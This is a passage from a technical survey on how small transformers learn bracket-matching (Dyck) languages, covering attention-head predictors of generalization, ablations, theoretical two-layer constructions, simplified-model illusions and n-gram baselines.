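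Depth and weight decay also predict the rule, so the heads might only reflect the network's configuration. Li and colleagues tested this on networks not used to fit the predictors. They measured the probability that a predictor ranks a random Nested network above a random non-Nested network, where 0.5 is chance. They compared the heads with the configuration alone and with general attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the average position of the attention.

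| Predictor | Networks chosen at random | Networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

For familiar configurations, the configuration itself was the best predictor, so there was no need to look inside the network. For new configurations, it predicted little better than chance, while the attention patterns were still informative. The general statistics don't refer to brackets or depth, yet they predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads. The advantage of the heads is that a researcher can see why they might be associated with nesting.

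### What happens when attention is flattened

To test whether the networks used these patterns, Li and colleagues replaced every head's attention weights with equal weights on all visible positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.5% on average, but the effect on the test strings was often large. Networks whose heads detected violations on the test strings rejected fewer of those strings after the change, so their nesting behaviour became weaker, while networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so their nesting behaviour became stronger. Changing one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

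Equal weights reduce the attention that violation-detecting heads give to the positions that make a string incorrect. If a string of 20 brackets has a single violation, that position gets only about a twentieth of the attention. Sign-matching heads normally put most of their weight on non-violations, because every test string ends at depth zero, which is not a violation. For these heads, equal weights increase the attention to violations.

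A gap in the training data could explain why such heads develop. Every training string that ends at depth zero is correctly nested, and a string that ends above or below zero is incorrect regardless of where its violations are. Training therefore never penalizes a head for ignoring violations in a string that ends at zero. The test results support this explanation, as a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings detected violations on the test strings. Li and colleagues leave the cause open, suggesting that the heads are either a side effect of learning Nested or a mechanism that malfunctions on new data. They do not think the heads are vestigial, because weight decay made them more common.

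Across the networks, the effect of flattening attention on familiar strings had a correlation of only 0.24 with its effect on the test strings. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the lost attention patterns on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. The correlation may also be weak partly because most networks lost very little accuracy on familiar strings, which left little variation to correlate. Either way, a researcher who flattened attention only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention pattern hardly mattered.

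### Prediction without a causal mechanism

The argument that Li and colleagues draw from these results began in the same researchers' workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024). Interpretability researchers usually test an explanation by intervening on the mechanism it describes. If the output changes as predicted, they call the explanation faithful. Li and colleagues argue that an explanation can also be useful because it predicts behaviour on new inputs, even if the structure it identifies does not produce that behaviour. They compare their method to twin studies in genetics, which can be informative without altering any genes. They call their aim instrumentalist, meaning that they judge a concept by the predictions it allows.

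Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) defend the causal standard in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They distinguish three levels of evidence. Observation supports claims about association, while intervention supports claims about the average effect of a change over the inputs tested. Claims about what would have happened on one particular input need still stronger evidence. In their view, many interpretability findings fail to generalize because researchers support claims at one level with evidence from a lower one.

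Li and colleagues mainly claim that hierarchical heads are associated with Nested across a population of networks. Observational evidence can support that claim, but it can't show that the heads carry out the nesting check, and for sign-matching heads the ablations contradict that stronger claim. A more serious objection is that the association may not hold outside the population in which it was found. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 on new configurations shows that it weakens even within a single task. The method also required a large population of networks and a test set that revealed which rule each one had learned. Neither is available for a single large model whose possible rules nobody has listed.

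There is also evidence that causal structure can help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after changes such as typing errors or a switch of language. Their best method took the model's internal value for a key step, such as whether a price is below a limit, inserted it into runs on other prompts, and checked whether the output changed as a known algorithm for the task requires. It came first in 8 of 10 out-of-distribution settings and on average scored 13.84% higher than earlier methods.

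This does not directly contradict Li and colleagues, because the tasks are different. Li and colleagues predicted a general rule from familiar inputs alone, whereas Huang and colleagues judged individual answers and could inspect the model while it processed the new input. Huang and colleagues also found that some internal features with strong causal effects predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right.

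Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that interpretations be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they rate attention patterns as failing all three. The hierarchical-head rule does better on falsifiability and prediction, because it has a fixed definition and makes predictions about new networks that could have turned out wrong. The criticism is fairer on reproducibility, since 23% of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings were not on the test strings.

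Results from larger models are mixed. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ranked 48 image classifiers by comparing their internal circuits, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on new kinds of image. But in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how language models would respond to edited prompts, and found that tools for reading the models' activations gave no improvement over reading the transcript.

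Li and colleagues also tested 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, a task closer to natural language. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the correct question begins with "does" but the first auxiliary is "doesn't". In 59 of the networks, an early head reliably attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. About 76% of these networks mostly followed the main-clause rule in the test, compared with roughly two thirds of all 79, so the head predicted the rule less well than in the bracket task. Ablating the heads had almost no effect on familiar or unfamiliar sentences. The heads again predicted behaviour that did not depend on them, but removing them did not strengthen the rule as it had in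 the bracket task. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket task as proof that such cases exist, not as a general pattern.

### Steering the choice with training data

*Patterning* uses the same bracket task to ask the reverse question: which training data would make a network learn a chosen rule? Its method relies on the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the training loss constrains the parameters around a solution. When λ is low, many changes to the parameters leave the loss almost unchanged. For two solutions A and B and n training examples, Bayesian theory gives the approximate log odds of A over B as

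n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n,

where L is the loss of each solution. Equal-Count and Nested both fit the training data perfectly, so the first term is zero and the theory favours the rule with the lower λ. Ordinary training does not sample from a Bayesian posterior, so applying the formula to trained networks is an assumption.

The researchers took 30 of the networks from Li and colleagues and estimated how giving more weight to each of 1,024 training strings would change λ. They then compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count, looking for strings that affected the two groups differently. Two types stood out:

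- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(()())))`. The estimates indicated that more of them would raise λ for Nested and so favour Equal-Count.
- "Almost equal" strings have totals that differ by two and tend to spend more steps below depth zero than above it, as in `)())()`. More of them should raise λ for Equal-Count and so favour Nested.

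The researchers generated thousands of new almost-nested strings and thousands of new almost-equal strings, used them to replace some of the ordinary incorrect strings, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. Average out-of-distribution accuracy was 31.0% with the original data. It fell to 0.4% with extra almost-nested strings, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. It rose to 49.7% with extra almost-equal strings.

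Both changes moved the networks in the intended direction, but only the almost-nested strings worked in the way the theory had predicted. The almost-equal strings were supposed to raise λ for Equal-Count, but they lowered it for all the networks measured, and most of all for those close to Nested. This may be because the two types of string differ in how many violations they contain. In both types the totals differ by two, so they should be about equally difficult for a network that only counts. But an almost-nested string has only two violations, at the very end, while an almost-equal string usually has many, so a network that looks for violations can easily reject it.

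Equal-Count and Nested both reject every string that the researchers added, so the labels in the new data were consistent with both rules. Changing how often certain incorrect strings appeared was enough to change which rule the networks learned. The almost-nested strings may have had the larger effect because they are rarer. Among 100,000 randomly generated strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal, so adding the same number of each increases the number of almost-nested strings by a much larger factor.

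## Brackets of several types: longer strings and deeper nesting

With one type of bracket, a network only needs to track how many brackets are open, but with two types it also needs to track their order. After `([` the only legal closing bracket is `]`, and after `[(` it is `)`. Both prefixes contain one round and one square opening bracket, so a network that tracks only the number of open brackets of each type gives the same answer for both.

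Keeping a separate counter for each bracket type still accepts some invalid strings. In `([)]`, the depth in round brackets runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the depth in square brackets runs 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither falls below zero and both end at zero, so the string passes the Dyck-1 test for each type, even though its brackets cross. The counters lose more information as the nesting gets deeper. Ten open brackets of two types can form 1,024 different stacks, but the two counters can hold only 11 different pairs of values for them.

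### Finding the last unmatched bracket in two layers

Yao and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to predict the legal next symbols in Dyck-(k,D). The first layer computes the depth at every position. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as the current position. This bracket is always the top of the stack, because another bracket can open at that depth only after the depth has fallen below that level, which closes the earlier bracket.

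The prefix `[]([]` shows the procedure:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[` | `]` | `(` | `[` | `]` |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Depth divided by position | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Last opening bracket at this depth | 1 | none | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Legal closing bracket | `]` | none | `)` | `]` | `)` |

The depth at position 5 is 1. The opening brackets at positions 1 and 3 both have that depth, and the later one gives the right answer.

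The first layer begins with the same average as in Dyck-1, d/i, the depth divided by the position. This number is not yet usable for matching, since a depth of 1 appears as 1, 1/3 or 1/5 depending on the position. The feed-forward network therefore forms two numbers,

(d/i, (D + 2 − d)/i),

and layer normalization rescales them to a vector of length one. The common factor 1/i disappears, and only a direction remains, with the angle

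θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d)).

Each depth now has its own angle, regardless of position. For D = 3, depths 0 to 3 have angles of about 0°, 14°, 34° and 56°.

In the second layer, position i gives position j the attention score

20D² cos(θ(d_i) − θ(d_j)) + 2o_j + j/n,

where o_j is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, and n is the length of the string. The first term is largest when the depths agree, the second favours opening brackets, and the third favours later positions. An opening bracket at the right depth scores more than 20D² + 2, and every other kind of position scores at most 20D² + 1. Attention goes to the highest score, and the last feed-forward network reads off that bracket's type. It marks the matching closing bracket as legal, along with every opening bracket if the depth is still below D.

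The limit D appears in the angles, in the factor 20D² and in the final check. The angles matter most for generalization. The depths from 0 to D must all fit within a quarter circle, so a higher limit puts them closer together, and the factor 20D² makes up for the smaller differences. With D = 10, neighbouring depths are 5 to 10 degrees apart. If we continue the same formula past the limit, the gap between depths 19 and 20 is less than 2 degrees. A network that had learned such angles from strings of depth 10 would have to make much finer distinctions on deeper strings, without any training on them.

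Yao and colleagues also give a version for unlimited depth, which replaces D with the string length n and needs n as an extra input. They doubt that transformers would learn it in training. According to *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), transformers with a fixed number of layers can recognize Dyck-k for any k if their numerical precision grows with the logarithm of n. So the depth limit reflects what transformers are likely to learn more than what they can express.

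A second construction by Yao and colleagues pairs brackets from the inside out. It uses D + 1 layers, one for each level of nesting and a final one that checks for errors or unmatched brackets. In `[()]`, the first layer pairs the round brackets and the second pairs the square ones.

Yao and colleagues trained networks on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400. With two or more layers, accuracy on closing brackets was near perfect at the training lengths for every positional encoding they tried. On the longer strings, it stayed near perfect only when the encoding was a single number proportional to the position, not when it used learned vectors or sine and cosine waves. With the single number, two-layer networks scored above 94% on longer strings in all 16 combinations of k from 2 to 128 and D from 3 to 15. None of the test strings were nested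 more deeply than the training strings.

### Why one layer is too few

Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, prove that a one-layer transformer must grow with the input to recognize even Dyck-(2,2). Their proof imagines two people, one who sees the odd positions of a string of length N and one who sees the even positions. They must exchange at least N − 1 bits to decide whether the string is in the language. Even in a row of adjacent pairs such as `()[]()`, one person holds the opening brackets and the other the closing ones, so they have to compare the bracket types in every pair.

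The same two people could compute the output of a one-layer transformer much more cheaply. Attention is a weighted average, so each person can add up their own half and send the result. For a network of width m with H heads and p-bit numbers, this takes 3mH(p + log N) bits. If the network decides Dyck-(2,2) correctly, that number must be at least N − 1, which gives

mH ≥ (N − 1) / (3(p + log N)).

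In experiments on Dyck-(2,2), one-layer networks of width 256 were near perfect on strings of up to 100 symbols but struggled on longer ones, while two-layer networks of width 64 were near perfect up to 400. The theorem alone cannot explain why the one-layer networks struggled. For strings of 400 symbols and 32-bit numbers, it requires only that mH be at least 4, and one layer of width 256 is far above that. The difficulty at these lengths is probably in training.

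### Stack-like attention in trained networks

A two-layer solution can exist without training finding it, but Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) saw something very like it in trained networks. Their paper, *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, was published the year before Yao and colleagues' construction. The networks had two layers with four heads each and learned to predict the legal next symbols in strings of 2 to 50 brackets. Only some of the networks received a special start symbol before every string.

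In the networks with a start symbol, the second layer put almost all of its attention on either the last unmatched opening bracket or the start symbol. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this by running a real stack alongside the network. They called an attention pattern compatible if, at every closing bracket they checked, at least one head gave its highest score to the bracket on top of the stack. With a start symbol, compatibility was perfect at the training lengths and stayed high on longer strings. Without one, it was almost zero for Dyck-2 even at lengths of 40 to 50, where accuracy was close to perfect, so these networks must have handled those strings in some other way.

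That other way did not extend to longer strings:

| Language and network | Accuracy at 76–100 symbols | Accuracy at 102–126 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, with start symbol | 100% | 100% |
| Dyck-1, without | 100% | 98.88% |
| Dyck-2, with start symbol | 93.34% | 58.82% |
| Dyck-2, without | 14.52% | 0.006% |

A string counts as correct here only if every predicted set is right. For networks with a start symbol, accuracy and compatibility had a correlation above 0.9 across lengths of 50 to 100. Accuracy on Dyck-2 also fell with depth, from about 94% at depth 10 to about 72% at depth 20. The strings had no depth limit, so longer ones could nest more deeply, and the table does not show the effects of length and depth separately. Yao and colleagues connect the decline to their construction, which relies on a mapping from depth to angle that is hard to learn for unlimited depths.

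### Matched pairs must cancel

Wen and colleagues proved that a network can solve the task without producing stack-like attention. They considered two-layer networks with a "minimal" first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth, and examined what the second layer must do with those outputs. The construction of Yao and colleagues has a first layer of this kind.

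Their argument relies on the fact that inserting a matched pair into a prefix doesn't change which brackets are unmatched, so the legal closing bracket stays the same. For example, `)` is the only legal closing bracket after both `([]` and `([][][]`. The predicted closing bracket must therefore be the same however many pairs we insert.

In the second layer, every bracket adds a vector to the sum at the last position. Let v be the sum for the original prefix, and let u_open and u_close be the contributions of the two halves of the inserted pair. After β insertions, layer normalization turns the sum into

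(v + β(u_open + u_close)) / ‖v + β(u_open + u_close)‖.

If u_open + u_close is not zero, the inserted pairs dominate as β grows, and the result approaches a direction that does not depend on v. But only v encodes which bracket is still open, so on a long enough string the network cannot determine whether the next closing bracket should be round or square. A network that is right at every length must therefore have u_open + u_close = 0.

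Each contribution is a fixed value vector multiplied by e^s, where s is the attention score that the bracket receives. If two contributions are to cancel for every possible last symbol, the ratio of their weights has to stay constant. This gives the *balance condition*:

s(open, q) − s(close, q) = s(open, q′) − s(close, q′)

for every matched pair and for any two closing brackets q and q′ at the last position. Wen and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary under mild assumptions. It is also sufficient if the first layer's outputs are sufficiently distinct and the feed-forward network after the second layer is large enough.

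The condition does not require a stack. Uniform attention satisfies it, because all the scores are equal and both sides are zero. A network with uniform attention can give the opening and closing brackets of each pair opposite value vectors, with a separate direction for every combination of type and depth. In `[]([]`, the square brackets cancel at both depths. Only the vector for "round, depth 1" remains, so the next closing bracket is `)`. For `([` the sum contains "round, depth 1" and "square, depth 2", while for `[(` it contains "square, depth 1" and "round, depth 2". The network can therefore distinguish these two prefixes, which a plain counter can't do.

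A network can solve the task by counting if it keeps a separate count for each bracket type at each depth, which takes k × D counts for k types and a maximum depth of D. The depth limit still matters, because a bracket at depth D + 1 needs a direction that nothing in training required the network to learn.

Attention can also look almost random, because the scores of opening brackets can vary freely with the last symbol as long as each closing bracket's score changes by the same amount as its partner's. Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, and these networks fitted the training distribution with more than 99% accuracy. Uniform attention requires a start symbol, because without one a prefix and the same prefix written twice produce identical averages, and the network cannot distinguish `(` from `((`. This may help explain why the start symbol made such a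 difference in Ebrahimi and colleagues' results.

Real networks train on strings of limited length and do not reach zero error, so Wen and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If the error on strings of length N is small enough, what remains after a matched pair cancels, relative to the total contribution of a short prefix, is at most a constant divided by N. Training on short strings therefore allows an imbalance that does no harm in training but adds up on longer strings.

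### How much attention varies between runs

To find out which solutions training produces, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head networks on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. The networks had to predict the last bracket of a prefix when that bracket was a closing one. All reached at least 97% accuracy in distribution, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like.

The researchers measured the difference between two networks as the sum of squared differences between their second-layer attention weights on the same prefix. They averaged this over 40 random initializations, using the prefix `[[[[]]]](((())))`:

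| Networks compared | Average attention variation |
|---|---|
| Standard, with a linear positional encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without positional encoding | 2.27 |
| Purely random attention patterns | 2.85 |
| With a fixed minimal first layer | 0.24 |

Standard networks that gave nearly the same answers thus differed in their attention almost as much as random patterns do. In the last row, however, the researchers fixed what the first layer computed, using one particular set of vectors for types and depths, and different initializations then led to similar attention. Other choices of vectors and learning rates again produced very different patterns, so the agreement depended on those details as well as the task.

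On prefixes of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length, accuracy was much lower, and networks that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then put a block of nested, fully matched brackets in front of a string s and added a penalty to the training loss for the squared difference between the network's outputs on s with and without the block. This reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long strings. The penalty directly trains the property that the proof relies on, that matched brackets make no difference to what follows. The blocks never nested more deeply than D, so the experiment shows an improvement in length generalization only.

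*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) trains models on Dyck-(30,5) strings of at most 40 symbols. One test uses random strings of up to 2,560 symbols. Another starts with a run of opening brackets and then repeats short matched pairs endlessly, so the open brackets stay fixed while the number of irrelevant symbols grows, much as in the proof by Wen and colleagues.

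### When the attention pattern does carry the solution

Non-stack-like attention is common but not universal. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer, one-head networks on Dyck-(20,10). At closing brackets, the second layer gave 98% to 99.7% of its attention to the top of the stack, compared with about 1.3% if attention were uniform. This result was stable across random seeds.

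They also tested whether the networks depended on this pattern by blocking attention to the top of the stack on harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types and a depth of up to 18. Accuracy on brackets at least ten positions from their partner fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with only 1.4 points when they blocked attention to a random position. By contrast, flattening the hierarchical heads of the one-type networks had barely affected performance on familiar strings.

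Sharma and colleagues could also read the depth from the networks' internal vectors with a simple linear predictor. Removing the directions the predictor used had almost no effect on accuracy, but this does not show that the networks ignored depth. Further interventions on the queries and keys indicated that these directions help determine where attention goes, as they would in Yao and colleagues' construction.

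The results may differ from those of Wen and colleagues because the tasks differ in size. With 2 types and 4 depths, a network that cancels matched pairs needs 8 directions, which fit easily into vectors of width 50. With 20 types and 10 depths it needs 200, but the networks of Sharma and colleagues had a width of at most 64, so looking up a single bracket may be the easier solution. Task size does not explain the results of Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose networks had a width of 256 and showed stack-like attention with as few as two types. However, their criterion was more lenient because only one of four heads had to match the stack.

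One training run may work differently from the others. Sharma and colleagues trained the same architecture on a templated English task, where the network had to match a verb to its subject despite other nouns in between. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs. The fourth run learned the task just as well but did not depend on that connection in the same way.

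### Simplified descriptions that fail on other strings

A researcher who finds stack-like attention might describe it briefly as "the second layer attends to the last unmatched bracket". In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how far such descriptions can be trusted. They replaced part of a trained network with a simpler version and compared the original and simplified networks on different kinds of strings.

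They trained two-layer networks with one head per layer and a width of 32 on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10). The test measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partner. The test strings differed in their structure, meaning the sequence of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. For instance, `([])` and `[()]` have the same structure. There were four sets of 20,000 strings:

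- *Seen structure*: structures that occurred in training, with different bracket types.
- *Unseen structure, short*: new structures, with at most 32 symbols.
- *Unseen structure, long*: new structures, with more than 32 symbols.
- *Unseen depth*: deeper strings, drawn from Dyck-(20,20).

The networks superficially resembled the construction of Yao and colleagues. The first layer attended broadly and appeared to calculate depth, and the second used the depth to find the last unmatched bracket. There were small deviations. For example, the first layer gave extra weight to the start symbol, and its value vectors also encoded position and bracket type, which the construction does not need.

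Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways. The first found the few directions along which the key and query vectors from 1,000 training strings varied most, and discarded the rest. The second grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. The third, which they call one-hot attention, left the vectors unchanged and gave all the attention to the position with the highest score. Researchers commonly use the first two methods to make a network's internal vectors easier to plot and interpret.

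| Test set | Accuracy of the original | Keys and queries reduced to four dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | 100% | Same prediction in nearly 100% of cases | Faithful |
| Unseen structure | Nearly 100% | Considerable deviation | Faithful |
| Unseen depth | About 75% | Considerable deviation | Slightly more accurate than the original |

On familiar structures, four of the network's 32 dimensions seemed to capture everything that mattered. On new structures, the original network remained almost perfect, but the version reduced to four dimensions made mistakes. Simplifying the network by clustering produced a similar gap. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network did poorly in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. A researcher who relied on these simplified versions would have underestimated how well the original network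 handles new structures.

The missing information was probably fine differences in depth. One of the strongest directions in the key and query vectors separated odd depths from even ones, which is useful because a bracket and the position that should attend to it always have the same parity of depth. But this direction does not distinguish depth 4 from depth 6, and the simplified networks often attended to a position whose depth was off by an even number. The original network did this too, though less often. On deeper strings, the vectors for neighbouring depths also lay closer together, as the angles in Yao and colleagues' construction would if continued past the limit.

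One-hot attention led to the opposite error, because it did better than the original on the deepest test set and matched it on all the others. At greater depths, the original often still gave its highest score to the right bracket, but so much attention went to other positions that the answer was wrong. A researcher who described the original as attending "to the last unmatched bracket", which is exactly what one-hot attention does, would therefore have expected more correct answers than it gave. No test on strings up to depth ten would have revealed this error.

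There are so many possible structures that a new random string almost always has one not seen in training, so strings with unseen structures are in-distribution by the usual definition. Friedman and colleagues also tested ordinary new strings from the training distribution, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with unseen structures. The reduced versions therefore failed on ordinary new strings. Their apparent accuracy came from the seen-structure test set, which was too easy because its strings were unusual, with at most 30 symbols. Only the deepest test set is clearly out-of-distribution.

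The same check on computer code gave mixed results. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer networks to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified network matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function, where agreement fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no noticeable gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because names and layout in real code also help to predict the right bracket.

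### Results on deeper nesting

Two-layer transformers can do better on deeper strings than the roughly 75% accuracy that Friedman and colleagues found. Sharma and colleagues used the same language, Dyck-(20,10), and the same number of layers and heads, and report at least 99.4% accuracy on both longer and deeper strings. They trained their networks, some of which were wider, for five times as many steps on a twentieth as many distinct strings. Neither study shows which of these differences explains the higher accuracy. It also matters how much deeper the test strings are than the training strings, since an angle-like code for depth should still work one or two levels past the training limit and then deteriorate.

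*MapFormer* (2025) tested larger increases in depth. It trained models on 560,000 Dyck-2 strings of length 32 and depth 4, then tested them on strings up to four times as long and up to 12 levels deeper. A standard transformer with two layers and two heads generalized less well than the paper's new architecture, whose positional encoding depends on the symbols. This makes sense for brackets, where the useful "position" is a symbol's place in the nesting rather than its distance from the start.

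*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) provides the clearest separation of length from depth. A small transformer that was trained on expressions with parentheses, at most 12 symbols long and nested at most one level deep, scored 100% on flat expressions of 1,000 symbols but 0% on `((id))`, which has five symbols and a depth of two. A test of length alone would have suggested that the transformer had learned the grammar.

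After deeper examples were added to the training data, the network could handle nesting up to depth 7 but could no longer handle long inputs. A neural cellular automaton, an architecture in which each cell updates based on its neighbours, showed the same trade-off under the same training scheme. The paper therefore attributes the trade-off to the training scheme, which generated short examples on the fly, rather than to the transformer.

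## Local statistics: predicting from the last few symbols

Many closing brackets come immediately after the bracket they close, so a network can often predict their type correctly without remembering the brackets opened earlier. *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018) describes the same difficulty in natural language, where hierarchical structure often correlates with word order.

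The simplest predictor of this kind is the n-gram predictor, which looks at the last n − 1 symbols and ignores everything before them. Its estimate of the probability that b comes next is

p(b | a₁ … aₙ₋₁) = count(a₁ … aₙ₋₁ b) / count(a₁ … aₙ₋₁),

where the counts run over the data it has seen. A bigram predictor (n = 2) sees one symbol back, and a trigram predictor (n = 3) sees two.

### Brackets seen through a window

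Suppose a program generates Dyck-(2,4) strings one bracket at a time. At depth 0 it opens a bracket or ends the string, and at depth 4 it closes one. At depths 1 to 3 it opens or closes with probability one half each. Every opening bracket is round or square with equal probability.

Opening brackets that lead to depths 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common. At depth 1 the program goes up as often as down, and every step down to 0 undoes an earlier step up from 0, so there are as many steps from 1 to 2 as from 0 to 1. The same argument applies at depths 2 and 3. After an opening bracket that leads to depth 1, 2 or 3, a closing bracket follows half the time. After one that leads to depth 4, it always follows. The share of opening brackets that close at once is therefore

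(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1) / 4 = 62.5%.

Each opening bracket has exactly one partner, so 62.5% of closing brackets directly follow their opener. A bigram predictor gets the type of all of these right. The other 37.5% follow another closing bracket, which gives no information about the type, so the predictor guesses and is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 62.5% + 18.75% = 81.25%.

A wider window raises the score. Continuing the same calculation gives these figures:

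| Symbols visible | Closing brackets whose opener is visible | Correct types | Possible contexts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 81.25% | 4 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 87.5% | 64 |
| 5 | 82.0% | 91.0% | 1,024 |
| 9 | 89.6% | 94.8% | 262,144 |
| 19 | 96.5% | 98.2% | about 275 billion |

Even widths are missing because the number of symbols between a bracket and its partner is always even, so an even width does no better than the odd width just below it. With 19 visible symbols, a table of counts would be far too large to fill, but a network could match brackets within the window and reach the same 98.2%. The network still would not have a stack, because nothing outside the window could affect its answer.

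A test can expose such a predictor by including a bracket that stays open for longer than the window. The prefixes `([][]` and `[[][]` end in the same four symbols, but one requires `)` and the other `]`. Adding more matched pairs makes the test work for any wider window, and the depth never exceeds two. Longer strings from the same program don't expose the predictor, since the bigram predictor's average stays at 81.25% at any length. Friedman and colleagues scored only closing brackets at least ten positions from their partner, which removes every case that a window of nine symbols can settle. Scoring whole strings is also stricter, because a string of 40 brackets typically contains seven or eight closing brackets that don't directly follow their opener, and the chance of guessing seven types correctly is 1 in 128.

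### When the local rule is the generating rule

In Dyck-(2,1), no bracket may open inside another. After `(` the only legal symbol is `)`, and after any closing bracket the string may end or open a new pair of either type. The last symbol determines what may follow, so a bigram predictor makes no mistakes at any length. Formal-language theorists call such languages strictly 2-local. A network that uses only the previous symbol has learned this language's generating rule, and a program extracted from it could be very short and complete.

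Parity, by contrast, depends on every bit, so a network that ignores even one can only guess. The same one-symbol window is exact for Dyck-(2,1), correct on about four fifths of the closing brackets in Dyck-(2,4), and useless for parity.

### How much data each level of a tree needs

Researchers wrote the simple grammar for brackets by hand. To study hierarchical languages more generally, they also generate context-free grammars at random. The rules of these grammars replace one symbol at a time, regardless of its neighbours. Each string starts from a single root symbol, which the rules expand into a tree whose leaves form the string.

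Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, generated strings from trees of a fixed shape and trained networks to predict the last symbol of each string. In one of their grammars, the root produces two symbols, each of those produces two more, and a third round gives a string of eight symbols, x₁ … x₈. Each level has v = 32 possible symbols, and each symbol can be expanded by any of m = 8 rules, each producing a different pair.

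The symbol x₇ has the same parent as x₈, so a single rule produced both and their correlation is strong. The symbols x₅ and x₆ share only a grandparent with x₈, and x₁ to x₄ share only the root. More random choices lie between these symbols and x₈, which weakens the correlation. If ℓ is the number of levels up to the nearest common ancestor, its typical size is

C_ℓ ≈ √((1 − m/v) / (v³ m^(2ℓ−1))).

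In a sample of P strings, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√(v²P). A real correlation stands out from this noise only if it is larger, which requires about

P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v)

strings. Each further level multiplies the requirement by m², here 64. Cagnetta and Wyart also derive how many symbols remain possible at the end of the string, on average, once a network can use everything up to level ℓ. For this grammar the formulas give:

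| Level | Symbols that become useful | Training strings needed | Possible last symbols remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 32 |
| 1 | x₇ | about 340 | 8.7 |
| 2 | x₅ and x₆ | about 22,000 | 3.1 |
| 3 | x₁ to x₄ | about 1.4 million | 1.7 |

A limited training set therefore acts like a limited context window. With 10,000 strings, a network can use x₇ but not x₅ or x₆, although it receives all of them as input. The transformers' error fell in steps as the training set grew, at sizes consistent with the predictions. When Cagnetta and Wyart showed the networks only the nearest symbols, the error stopped falling at the training-set size where more distant symbols would have started to help. They found a similar relationship between training-set size and useful context in Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles.

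Within its effective window, such a network does more than count n-grams. This grammar can produce about 67 million (32 × 8⁷) different strings of eight symbols, and an n-gram predictor would have to see all of them. The threshold of 1.4 million is much lower because a network can group pairs that correlate with their surroundings in the same way. Such pairs usually have the same hidden parent symbol, so the group can stand for that symbol, and the network can repeat the grouping one level up.

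Local statistics can therefore lead to the full grammar. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) extended the argument to trees whose shape varies because rules produce either two or three symbols. This is harder because the learner must also work out where each group begins and ends, when three adjacent symbols may come from one rule or from parts of two. The task is to identify the root symbol of a string. The paper's algorithm measures how adjacent pairs and triples correlate with the root, infers the lowest level of rules, replaces the string's symbols with the hidden symbols that produced them, and repeats the process. The amount of data it needs grows only as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size. Convolutional networks and transformers needed about as much data as this predicts, although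 that doesn't prove they follow the same steps.

### What a network holds if training stops early

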